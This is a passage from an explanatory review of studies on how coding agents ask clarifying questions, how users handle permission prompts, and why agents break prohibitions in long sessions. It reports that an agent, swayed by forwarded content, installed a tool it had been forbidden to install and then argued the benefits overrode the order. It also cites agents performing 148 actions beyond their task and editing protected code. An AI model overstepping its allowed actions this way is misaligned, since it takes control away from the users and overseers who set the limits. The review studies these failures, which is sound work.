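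Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the full issue, though real users may know more than they wrote there, or less. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions from CLARITI's training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano, with a similar share of 33.9%, solved 29.6% of the issues, so something else about the questions must also have become worse.

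Many questions are unnecessary because the agent could find the answer itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking, while Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away. Claude obtained almost as much information with 4.0 questions on average as Qwen did with 6.0. This is consistent with the simulated tasks, where searching also gave good results.

Agents can also test whether the answer to a question would matter. ClarifyGPT (2024) has a model write several versions of a program and asks about points where they behave differently. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this approach produces many unnecessary questions, while models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary ones. CONTRA tries to keep only the questions whose answers would change how the code behaves. With all four coding agents in its evaluation, including one built on GPT-5.5, it achieved the best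 balance between avoiding unnecessary questions and asking necessary ones.

### When to ask

Gulati and colleagues also measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied the information partway through, so the agent didn't have to notice the gap or ask. They ran each task three times in each condition, for over 6,000 runs in total. The cells below show how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded, for short tasks that involve calling tools and for code repair:

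| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, coding | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, coding | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
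| Constraint, coding | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the usual number of actions was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 30% lost three-quarters of the benefit. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so one wrong choice can use up much of the run.

In the coding tasks, even an answer after 90% of the run helped, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer at all. Results fell clearly below the baseline only for data sources in the tool tasks, by about two cases out of 28. Late answers may help more in coding because an agent can still rewrite a function near the end. Some of the coding tasks were also so short that all five injection points fell on the first action.

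When the models decided when to ask, they tended to ask later than was best for unclear goals. GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude's 50%. The advice to explore first doesn't require waiting that long. If the shop's agent will take sixty actions, the first 10% is six, enough to run the tests, open a few failing ones and ask whether the features they check still exist.

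### Using the answer

When *Ambig-SWE* required agents to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the short issues, up to 74% more than without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full versions, but Llama 3.1 reached only 54%. Some of Llama's shortfall comes from its questions, which were often too general to bring out much detail.

Agents also sometimes get useful information and don't use it. The simulated user could tell them which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues where it got this information and 37.9% of the others, while Qwen 3 Coder solved 52.4% with the information and 55.4% without it. In its logs, Qwen often received the file names and then searched the project for the same files anyway. The models chose when to ask for file names, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty, but searching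 for files the user had already named clearly wasted the answer.

Asking questions improved the agents' results in these tests but didn't save them any work. Claude Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average with questions and 65 without, and Qwen took about 65 either way.

*SWE-Clar*, a benchmark from October 2026, scores clarification and implementation separately. An agent first questions a simulated client, then answers questions about the requirements, and the software it builds has to pass acceptance tests. This should make it easier to distinguish an agent that never learned a requirement from one that learned it and then ignored it.

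### Alternatives to a question

An agent that hasn't noticed an ambiguity won't ask about it, but it can still show how it interpreted the task by restating it in specific terms. If a developer asks it to clean up the test suite, it could reply, "I'll repair the nine failing tests, delete none and leave everything in the payments folder alone." She can then object to any part she didn't intend. "I'll clean up the test suite" only repeats her ambiguous wording, so she can't tell whether the agent has misunderstood.

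A plan can show users what an agent has assumed. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people use a spreadsheet agent with and without a planning mode, for tasks such as making a household budget. In planning mode, the agent asked questions and then showed a plan of at most seven steps. If someone skipped a question, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan instead of asking again.

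People answered 88 of the 99 questions. With planning, they spent an average of 1.4 turns refining the finished spreadsheet, compared with 2.2 without it, and the model produced about a third fewer tokens. But the tasks took longer (10.4 minutes versus 8.8), and the spreadsheets had similar contents either way. Most participants preferred planning. These were fifteen-minute tasks that were easy to redo. Planning might save time on longer jobs, where a wrong start wastes more work.

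The questions seem to have drawn out more requirements than the plan did. Participants stated 37% of their new requirements in reply to questions and 7% after seeing a plan. Ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan. The plan may have had less effect because the questions had already settled the important points, or because people don't read plans very critically. One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of everyday assistants, mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

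The agent could also guess and list its assumptions in the final report. This takes very little of the user's time during the work. Without such a list, she may have to search the whole history for the mistake, as participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) did when an agent failed. A line such as "I counted customers as churned after 30 days without a login" would help her find it quickly. But a final report comes too late to prevent damage done during the work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) therefore combines asking with reporting. Its agent must ask about consequential choices before it carries out a plan, and it reviews any recorded ambiguities again before it reports.

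Often the agent can do the reversible part first and ask later. The shop's agent could repair the tests that clearly check current features, leave the doubtful ones untouched and ask about them when the developer gets back. The gym assistant could have checked whether it could move its user up the waitlist without removing anyone. In the simulated tasks of *Agents' Last Doubt*, always making a reversible change scored 0.039 below the best single option, a much smaller loss than from always asking. But a change should count as reversible only if the user can undo it without much effort, which is unlikely when several hundred changed lines are mixed in with good work.

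### Too few questions or too many

Some researchers think agents ask too few questions because of how developers train them. *Ambig-SWE* suggests that rewarding only finished tasks doesn't teach a model to ask for information and adapt to the answer. Qwen 3 Coder's failure to ask questions fits this explanation, and the results from CLEAT and CLARITI show that training models to ask good questions can help. None of this proves that completion rewards caused models to ask too few questions, because the experiments didn't vary those rewards.

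These experiments also leave out much of what makes questions annoying, because a simulated user replies at once, has the full issue at hand and never gets tired. Opponents of frequent questions argue that they defeat the purpose of delegating, and that people who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve.

A lot of evidence supports the second part of that claim. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But Claude Code's real users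 approve 97% of permission prompts, although most of those prompts are probably harmless.

Fatigue within a session can't be the main explanation, since 83% of testers missed the command even early on. They may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

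Letting users choose which actions need approval doesn't necessarily stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote these rules, but the agent still carried out 148 actions beyond its task. The participants had personally approved 133 of them.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to clarifying questions. A permission prompt covers a single command, and the user only has to click "approve" for the work to continue. The developer can't answer "Should I repair these tests or delete them?" with a reflexive yes, though she could if the agent asked, "Shall I go ahead and clean up the tests?" People also seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission requests. Some users may reject a plan just to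 ask for changes, but they still have to read it first. The spreadsheet users answered 88 of 99 questions, which also suggests that people are willing to engage with an agent's questions. However, they did so in a single session with a researcher watching, and might be less patient with an agent that asked them four questions every morning.

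## Why prohibitions are harder to follow than requirements

When an agent asks good questions, many of the answers it must obey are prohibitions. It can break a rule like "Do not touch the payments module" in three ways. It may overlook the "not" and treat payments as part of the job. It may know the module is off limits but misjudge what belongs to it, for instance by deciding that a shared rounding function doesn't count. Or it may understand that the rule covers the function but edit it anyway, because it would normally fix broken code.

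Prohibitions are common. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analyzed prompts that developers had written into their programs and found that about 31% of the prompts contained at least one negative instruction.

Several studies report that models break prohibitions more often than requirements. Their results fit at least as well with the narrower explanation that models struggle to follow instructions that go against their default behavior, whether those instructions forbid something or require it. Models would then break prohibitions more often because people mostly forbid things the agent would otherwise do.

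### Getting the "not" and its boundary right

In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze showed that language models of the time often completed a sentence and its negation with the same word. For example, they completed "birds cannot" with "fly". Today's coding agents probably rarely make this mistake when a rule is short and clear, but some robots still do.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. On five household tasks, the robot succeeded in 91.6% of trials when the instruction was positive and in 12.4% when it contained an exclusion, such as "Give me a tool, except the knife". In the cooking task, it failed all 50 trials with an exclusion. Picking one of two objects at random should succeed almost half the time, so the robot seems to have often reached for the object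 the user had ruled out.

The researchers then added a small set of trainable layers to the model and trained them by pairing each instruction that contained an exclusion with positive instructions that satisfied it, without recording any new robot movements. Success on exclusions rose to 88.8%, while success on positive instructions barely changed (90.8%). The robot already had the physical skills, so the original failures came from how it handled language. However, the method adapts a robot to a given set of exclusions, so the result doesn't show that the robot would understand a new kind of exclusion. It is also weak evidence about coding agents, whose models have seen far more prohibitions in training.

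Even a model that understands "not" can misjudge what a prohibition covers, like the agent that misread "except those of mine" and changed file permissions everywhere. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Hanzhang Tang, 2026) includes a test that shows how hard it can be to tell this mistake from a lack of restraint. The model had to write a program that used a raw socket, a basic network connection, and did not use urllib, a Python library for working with web addresses. In all nine runs, it used a socket for the connection but used a urllib function to split up the address.

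Hanzhang Tang suggests that the model fell back on a habit, and that a ban on a whole library may also be too broad to follow easily. The model may have treated the ban as covering only network requests, since the alternative it was supposed to use makes such requests. It obeyed seven other bans in every run, including one on a common way of inserting values into text.

### What happens when a model tries not to say a word

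Researchers have studied restraint in most detail with forbidden words. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each call for a one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is". Rana measured how likely the model was to give the expected word, then added an instruction not to use that word and generated 16 answers per prompt. (The figures here come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments after finding errors in the first.)

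The model broke the prohibition in 5% of answers when it had originally had less than a 20% chance of saying the word, and in 44% when it had had at least an 80% chance. If $P_0$ is the original chance, the fitted curve is

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.95 - 2.76 P_0}},$$

which gives about 17% for a word the model would have said half the time. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

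Negative constraints helped on average, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "backfire". Rana's figures imply that prohibiting a word lowered its probability by about 0.56 for the words the model was most likely to produce. For the least likely words, the prohibition made almost no difference on average, because small decreases for most prompts roughly cancelled out large increases for a few.

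For 624 of the prompts, the model's top choice under the prohibition still contained the forbidden word. Rana divides these failures into three groups:

- In 27.2%, the prohibition had raised the probability of the word. Rana calls this priming, because naming the word seems to have brought it to the fore.
- In 39.9%, the prohibition had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough.
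- In 32.9%, the prohibition had made little difference.

The probability also rose in 12.8% of the successes, or about 240 prompts, more than the 170 failures with priming. The model failed on about 41% of the prompts where the prohibition had raised the word's probability and on 22% of the others. So naming the forbidden word carries some risk, but it doesn't explain most of the failures.

Rana also looked for where successes and failures diverge inside the model. This model processes text in 28 layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if it stopped after any one of them. The expected word became likely only in the last six layers. Its probability then fell again when the model obeyed the prohibition, but kept rising when the model failed.

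In these last layers, the attention components, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text, push against the forbidden word, while the feed-forward components, which process each position separately, push towards it. Among the most likely words, the final layer's push towards the forbidden word was stronger in failures than in successes (12.4 versus 9.7 on the model's internal scoring scale), and the push against it was weaker (0.8 versus 1.2).

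To test whether these layers are responsible for the prohibition's effect, Rana took 250 prompts and replaced the model's internal state in one layer with its state from a run without the prohibition. In the late layers, the replacement raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in successes, as expected if the prohibition had been suppressing it. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the prohibition had been promoting the word. These 250 prompts probably overstate how common such priming is, because Rana chose them evenly across the range of $P_0$, and priming is most typical of failures with unlikely words.

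*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) is named after the psychologist Daniel Wegner's experiments, in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found it hard to keep the bear out of their minds. The researchers gave nine open models instructions of the form "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and measured how likely each model was to say X next. The forbidden word rebounded most strongly after text on a related topic and least after repetitive text. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

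The main measure in this study compares the word's probability with its probability after the longest distractions, not after a prompt that never mentioned it. Some of the rebound may therefore just reflect that the word appeared recently, as it also would have after "please mention X". Mann and colleagues trace the rebound to the middle layers, but Rana found no effect of the prohibition in those layers at the point where the model answers. They used different models and tasks, so both may be right.

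Both studies test the words a model produces rather than its tool actions. A model can produce "Paris" in a single step, while an agent has to choose a file and write an edit, often after reasoning in which it could recall the rule. Neither study shows that naming the payments module makes an agent more likely to edit it.

### Prohibitions in a long conversation

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tests a setting closer to agent work. Across 4,416 trials, 12 models investigate a simulated server fault using tools to read files, run commands and search logs. Early on, the agent reads a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed incident report, and a program checks the report against all eight rules.

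The percentages below show how often the report followed each rule. They come from conversations without the extra tool descriptions that Gamage added in other trials:

| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| | No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| | Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | No bullet points | 60% | 27% | 10% |
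| | End with an audit marker | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| | Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | No bullet points | 77% | 60% | 63% |
| | End with an audit marker | 43% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | All eight rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that requirements survive long conversations and prohibitions don't. Mistral fits this pattern quite well. Its compliance with two of the three requirements stayed at 100% throughout, and its compliance with the third never fell below 93%. Gemma is an exception, with no violations in 178 trials of this kind and two in another 185 with the extra tool descriptions. The reason is unknown.

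The other two models fit this pattern less well. Qwen often broke a requirement by failing to end its report with the audit marker, and Nemotron followed that requirement more often in longer conversations. The gap between requirements and prohibitions also disappears without the bullet-point rule. At turn 25, the three models that had trouble with that rule followed the requirements 91% of the time on average and the other four prohibitions 93% of the time.

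Models have a strong habit of using bullet points, and a request for an incident timeline makes them even more likely to do so. They have much less reason to use the word "however", which another rule banned, and the three models almost never broke that rule.

All eight rules concern formatting. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal service hostnames", but acknowledges that nobody knows yet whether compliance with formatting rules and secrecy rules declines at the same rate. Developers train models to protect secrets but presumably not to avoid bullet points, so compliance with secrecy rules may decline more slowly. The study reports results for individual rules for only four of the 12 models. For the other eight, it reports only how often a model broke at least one rule.

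The comparison is also somewhat unfair to prohibitions, because a single bullet in a long report breaks the rule against them, while a single mention of the incident number satisfies that requirement. More opportunities make the prohibition easier to break, as in the earlier example of forty actions near the payments code, but make the requirement easier to meet. Suppose a report has ten independent opportunities for each. A model with a 3% chance of using a bullet at each opportunity breaks the prohibition in about 26% of reports. A model with only a 30% chance of mentioning the incident number at each opportunity misses all ten, and so fails the requirement, in $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, of reports. "Run the tests before each commit" doesn't have this advantage, since the agent has to comply every time.

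A model's own earlier replies may widen the gap. Each reply that contains the incident number gives the model an example to copy, and so does each reply with bullet points. Gamage couldn't separate this effect from other ways a long history may weaken an instruction.

### The pull of habit

Experiments with coding rules give more direct evidence about habits. In his main experiment, Hanzhang Tang gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each, two of which went against how a model would usually write the program. Across 247 complete runs, the models broke these unusual rules in 46 of 494 checks (9.3%) and the ordinary ones in 1 of 988. Writing the rules as short tags, brief phrases or full sentences made no detectable difference.

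Two styling rules for web pages account for 36 of the 46 failures. Models broke these two rules in 81% and 90% of runs, but broke the remaining unusual rules only about 2% of the time. One of the two was mainly a requirement to use CSS Modules, which keep a page's styling in separate files, although it also banned a popular alternative. The task also required all the code to be in a single file, so a few of these failures came from contradictory instructions.

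In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of rules. They scored 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 256 rules in realistic coding tasks. They identified which rules opposed the models' habits partly by running tasks without the rules and checking what the models did, and partly by judgment. Every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower on rules that opposed its habits than it did overall.

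Comparing the score on rules that oppose a model's habits with the overall score understates the effect, because those rules account for just over half of the results behind the overall score. The average gap between them and the remaining rules is about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, followed about 79% of the rules that opposed its habits and about 94% of the others.

Huang and colleagues also report that failures concentrate on rules that require an action, whereas one would expect the opposite if prohibitions were generally harder to follow. But requirements make up 60% of the collection the rules came from, so they might account for most of the failures even if they were no harder to follow.

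Reasoning may help a model override its habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested instructions that contradict common training practice, such as writing code without comments or giving advice without lists. The best model scored 75.66 out of 100 on the English questions. Versions of a model that reasoned before answering did better than versions that didn't. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 54.2 with reasoning and 40.3 without it. These models are now old, and current ones probably do better.

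In their study of complaints, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues traced far fewer constraint violations to habits than these experiments would suggest, but a chat log seldom shows what the agent would have done without the rule.

### Agents that left a forbidden tool alone

Current agents can be very reliable at avoiding a forbidden action. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices and handling refunds. The agent had to complete every item in a queue, but it could complete one of them only by using a forbidden tool. In the invoice task, the prompt included the rule that this tool "is reserved for the AP manager and is prohibited for assistants" (AP means accounts payable).

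In 840 runs, the agents never used the forbidden tool. They set the impossible item aside, as the rules required, whether they reasoned a little or a lot.

No violations in a limited number of runs doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an agent breaks a rule in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

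$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Xu and Wu report limits of 3.50% for each group of 84 runs with one version of the model and 5.21% for each group of 56 runs with the other. Pooling all 840 runs would lower the limit to about 0.36% only if the runs were independent, but they repeat the same 14 tasks.

The temptation was also weaker than it sounds. Some runs included a message that the forbidden tool would count towards the target, but the agent had usually set the item aside before the message arrived. The item was still open in only 30 runs, and those runs alone are compatible with a violation rate of up to 9.5%.

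Several features of these tasks probably made the prohibition easy to follow. It covered one specific tool, so its boundary was clear. The agents had no habit of using that tool, and the rules included another way to handle the blocked item. The tasks were short, at about 16 tool calls. The shop's agent would face a vaguer boundary after longer work, and coding agents are in the habit of fixing faulty functions.

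*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case from real use in which an agent had a general instruction to be resourceful and improve the system, and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After receiving forwarded content that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent installed the tool without permission. It later said the benefits were so high that this "surely invalidates" the earlier order to stand down. An agent's explanation after the fact isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, and a single incident can't show how often this happens. But the agent could evidently still refer to the prohibition, so it seems to have understood the prohibition and failed to hold back.

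### Should users rephrase prohibitions?

Guides to writing prompts often advise users to say what they want instead of what they don't. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullet points of under twenty words each. This is good advice for matters of style, if only because the new version is much more specific. The guide reserves prohibitions for hard boundaries, such as not modifying files outside a permitted folder, and the payments rule is a boundary of this kind.

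Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested the effect of wording in a rule file. They took 86 coding tasks and added a rule that every new or changed Python function must carry a certain comment, phrased in four ways. Two of the models ran in Claude Code and followed the rule often enough for a useful comparison:

| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
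|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment ..." | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment ..." | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment ..." | 70.7% | 17.3% |

Sonnet's compliance dropped from 71.6% to 17.3%, while the corresponding difference for Opus isn't statistically significant. But the rule is really a requirement, and the last version turns it into a double negative. The experiment therefore shows that stating a requirement as a prohibition can reduce compliance, but not that a real prohibition works better when reworded as a requirement. The "if" version contains no negation and still halved Sonnet's compliance, so sentence structure matters too. Tsuchida and colleagues used only one sentence for each style, which makes it hard to say exactly what caused the differences.

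*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found a similar pattern with instructions that ask for an exact count. One version with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points, but another had about the same compliance as the positive version. Moving the target towards the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance by 18.2 points, almost as much as the worst negative wording.

Some evidence suggests that telling a model what to do instead helps. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models played simulated users, and a trait from the assigned role sometimes spilled over into unrelated answers. An instruction that supplied a default answer limited this in more cases than a bare prohibition did. However, simulating users is very different from working as an agent with tools.

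Stating an alternative doesn't always help either. The rule in Gamage's policy file, "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points", included one, but the models still broke it far more often than the plain ban on headings. The urllib ban also came with an alternative, but not for the part of the job where the model broke the rule.

Automatic rephrasing can help agents follow exclusions but make them worse at following other instructions. Li and colleagues had a small model rewrite each robot instruction as a positive command. In simulation, success on exclusions rose from 2.60% to 55.70%, but success on instructions that were already positive fell from 92.77% to 71.58%. The rewriting model still has to understand the exclusion, and it can introduce errors into instructions that didn't need rephrasing. A stronger model would presumably do better.

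The shop developer could replace "Do not touch the payments module" with "Edit only files in the tests folder". This draws a clearer boundary and also protects the basket code. But it forbids more than she intended, since the agent may need to change a settings file elsewhere. It is also still a prohibition in effect, because "only" rules out every other file. A purely positive version, such as "Focus on the tests", would leave the agent free to edit the payments module.

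A better option is probably to keep the prohibition and add what the agent should do when it can't finish the task without breaking it: "Do not change any payments code. If a test fails because of it, leave the test failing and list it in your report." The office agents had a similar instruction for the item they couldn't complete. None of these experiments tests whether the second sentence makes a coding agent more likely to obey the first, but it takes seconds to write and makes clear that she would rather have a failing test than a changed payments module.

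## Constraints that are still in view but stop being followed

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context window, as the database agent did when it proposed dropping an index on the protected payments tables.

Nothing in the basic agent loop compares an action with the user's rules before the harness carries it out. A rule matters only as much as the model weighs it when it chooses the action. Language models do this weighing through attention, a mechanism that gives each earlier token a share of influence on the next one. The shares add up to one, so the tokens compete. In a simplified version, a rule that scores $r$ times as high as an average token, among $n$ other tokens, gets a share of

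$$\frac{r}{r+n}.$$

If $r$ is 1,000, the rule gets half of the attention when there are 1,000 other tokens and about 1% when there are 100,000. Real models combine many attention components, and some can pick out one relevant sentence in a very long text. The formula is therefore a possible explanation for how a long history could weaken a rule's effect, not evidence that this happens in real models.

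### Distance and volume of text

McMillan's CLAUDE.md experiment, published in May 2026, is the most direct test with a coding agent. It also produced the earlier result on file length. He ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most sessions, CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked", and a program checked whether it had. The agent never wrote this comment in sessions without the rule, so each comment suggests that the model had received the rule.

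| What McMillan varied | Range | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule | line 2 to line 250 | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of rule files | one, two or four | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | absent or present | 63.7% or 64.1% |

None of these made a detectable difference. The last result is surprising because the second file told the agent not to put such comments inside a function. The data favour no effect for length and contradiction, but differences of up to about 6 percentage points remain possible for position and the number of files.

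The odds that the agent included the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function it wrote within a session. If the first function has an 80% chance of getting the comment, the fifteenth would have about a 64% chance.

McMillan hadn't planned to study this pattern. He noticed it while analysing the data, and he wants an independent replication before anyone relies on it. The trend is unlikely to be random noise, since it is very strong statistically and also appeared in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6. But he didn't design the experiment to find out what causes the decline.

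The average also hides a lot of variation. In three of the tasks, the agent wrote about 15 to 18 functions per session. The table shows how often it added the comment in component files, which hold reusable parts of a web page:

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Restructure a sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
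| Add a login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

In the dashboard and sidebar tasks, compliance stayed high in the files for whole pages and layouts, even late in the session. Growing distance from the rule can't easily explain that, or the recovery in the login task. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, when the history was still fairly short, and the agent included the comment in 55% of the functions after that. So it seems to have applied the rule on and off rather than forgotten it at some point.

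The agent mentioned the rule in about 10% of the sessions. In those sessions, it still left the comment out of 28% of the functions, so noticing a rule does not ensure that the agent follows it.

Each of these sessions consisted of one request and typically about 14 passes through the loop, so they provide little evidence about jobs that last all day. In Gamage's simulated server investigations, which ran for up to 25 turns, compliance with some rules fell sharply, and it tended to fall faster for prohibitions than for requirements.

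A rule's position in a prompt may affect whether some models follow it. Earlier research on question answering found that models use information best when it is at the start or end of a long text and worst when it is in the middle. McMillan found no such dip. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude and Gemini models were more likely to follow constraints that came later in a prompt, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models showed a different pattern. Putting a rule last may therefore help with one model but not with another.

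### Many rules at once

A rule also competes with other rules. Suppose the shop's CLAUDE.md contains 20 rules and the agent follows each one in 98% of its runs. If the failures are independent, all 20 rules hold in

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

of runs. The agent breaks at least one rule in about a third of its runs, even though the developer would rarely see it break any particular one.

Independence is doubtful, though. Failures may cluster because some jobs are harder than others, or because one mistake breaks several rules. All 20 rules would hold in 98% of runs if the failures all fell in the same runs, and in 60% ($1 - 20 \times 0.02$) if no two fell in the same run. The 67% figure is close to the lower end of this range, so clustering would mostly raise it.

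*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that failures to follow constraints cluster in some instructions. The researchers collected 707 instructions for 50 real agent applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints each, and scored single responses from models that are now old. o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of individual constraints, the highest score of any model tested, and followed 26.9% of the instructions in full, slightly below the top score of 27.2% by QwQ-32B. If failures were independent and every instruction had 11.9 constraints, o1-mini would have followed only about 0.2% in full. Part of the gap exists because some instructions had fewer constraints and because the researchers didn't count conditional constraints whose condition wasn't met. But some instructions were probably also much easier than others.

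The larger problem with the calculation is the assumption that the 98% stays the same however many rules there are. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short essays under 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. On average, the chance that a model followed any one of $k$ rules was about

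$$0.72 \times 0.922^{k-1},$$

which gives 72% for a single rule and 41% for each of eight. The models followed all eight in only 5.7% of essays. GPT-5.5 did best, but even its success rate for complete sets fell below 50% at seven rules.

Within each model, two rules failed together only slightly more often than chance would predict. It may therefore be reasonable to treat rule failures as independent for tasks of similar difficulty, as long as the calculation uses the per-rule compliance rate measured with the actual number of rules. For example, if a model follows a single rule in 98% of runs but follows each rule in only 95% when there are 20, it would follow all 20 in about 36% of runs, not the 67% calculated from the single-rule rate.

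The exact percentages from the essays won't carry over to coding, where few rules are as awkward as avoiding a letter. As more rules were added, compliance with rules about structure fell about twice as fast, relative to its original level, as compliance with rules about words. It fell fastest for rules that a model has to keep track of throughout the essay.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. With 80 rules, no model wrote an essay that satisfied all of them, in any of the four list formats tested. A model can follow most of the rules and still fail this test. One that followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in under 2% of essays. One very hard rule, such as a narrow word count, could also keep every essay from passing.

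Models still seem able to follow these rules. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to 90–100%, according to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of such experiments.

Additional constraints can also damage the work itself. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) tested coding agents on building the same web service, with 19 operations, under increasingly strict conditions. At the lowest level, the agent only had to use a certain web framework. At the highest, it also had to arrange the code in four layers, store the data in a certain database, and access the database through a certain library. Among the eight combinations of agent and model that did reasonably well at the lowest level, the average share of checks passed fell from 78% at that level to 49% at the highest.

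The agents mostly obeyed the constraints but wrote code that didn't work, although the name "constraint decay" suggests that they stopped obeying them. A run that breaks a constraint scores zero, but removing this penalty only reduces the average drop from 30 points to 28. When GPT-5.2 sorted the failed runs of two models, it labelled only 1% of one model's failures as constraint violations and none of the other's.

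The drop also depends on which constraints are added, not just how many. On average, the score fell by 19.3 points when the PostgreSQL database was required, 9.1 when the four layers were required, and less than 2 when a particular access library was required. A database gives the agent more to get wrong, so some of the decline probably comes from the harder task rather than from competition between instructions. Even so, developers should be aware that an agent can follow every rule about how to build something and still deliver software that doesn't work.

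### Rules that depend on changing facts

Suppose the shop developer had written, "Do not touch the payments module until the other team has merged its changes." The agent would have to remember the rule, check whether the merge has happened, and connect the two before editing a payments file.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this kind of rule in a small simulated file system. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file and must never touch a locked one. At the start, it sees which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces the file's name, but not whether it is now locked. The full record of events stays in the prompt, so the agent can always work out the current locks.

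Qwen3-8B, a small open model, targeted locked files in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it had to give its command immediately. The rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3% when it could write out its reasoning first.

Losing track of the flips could explain some of these violations. But the model also broke the rule on files whose lock had never changed, in 12.8% of its attempts without reasoning and at most 0.4% with reasoning. To handle those files correctly, it needed only the rule and the lock status from the opening message. Both were in the prompt with or without reasoning, so the model must have failed to use information it had.

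Other results support this reading:

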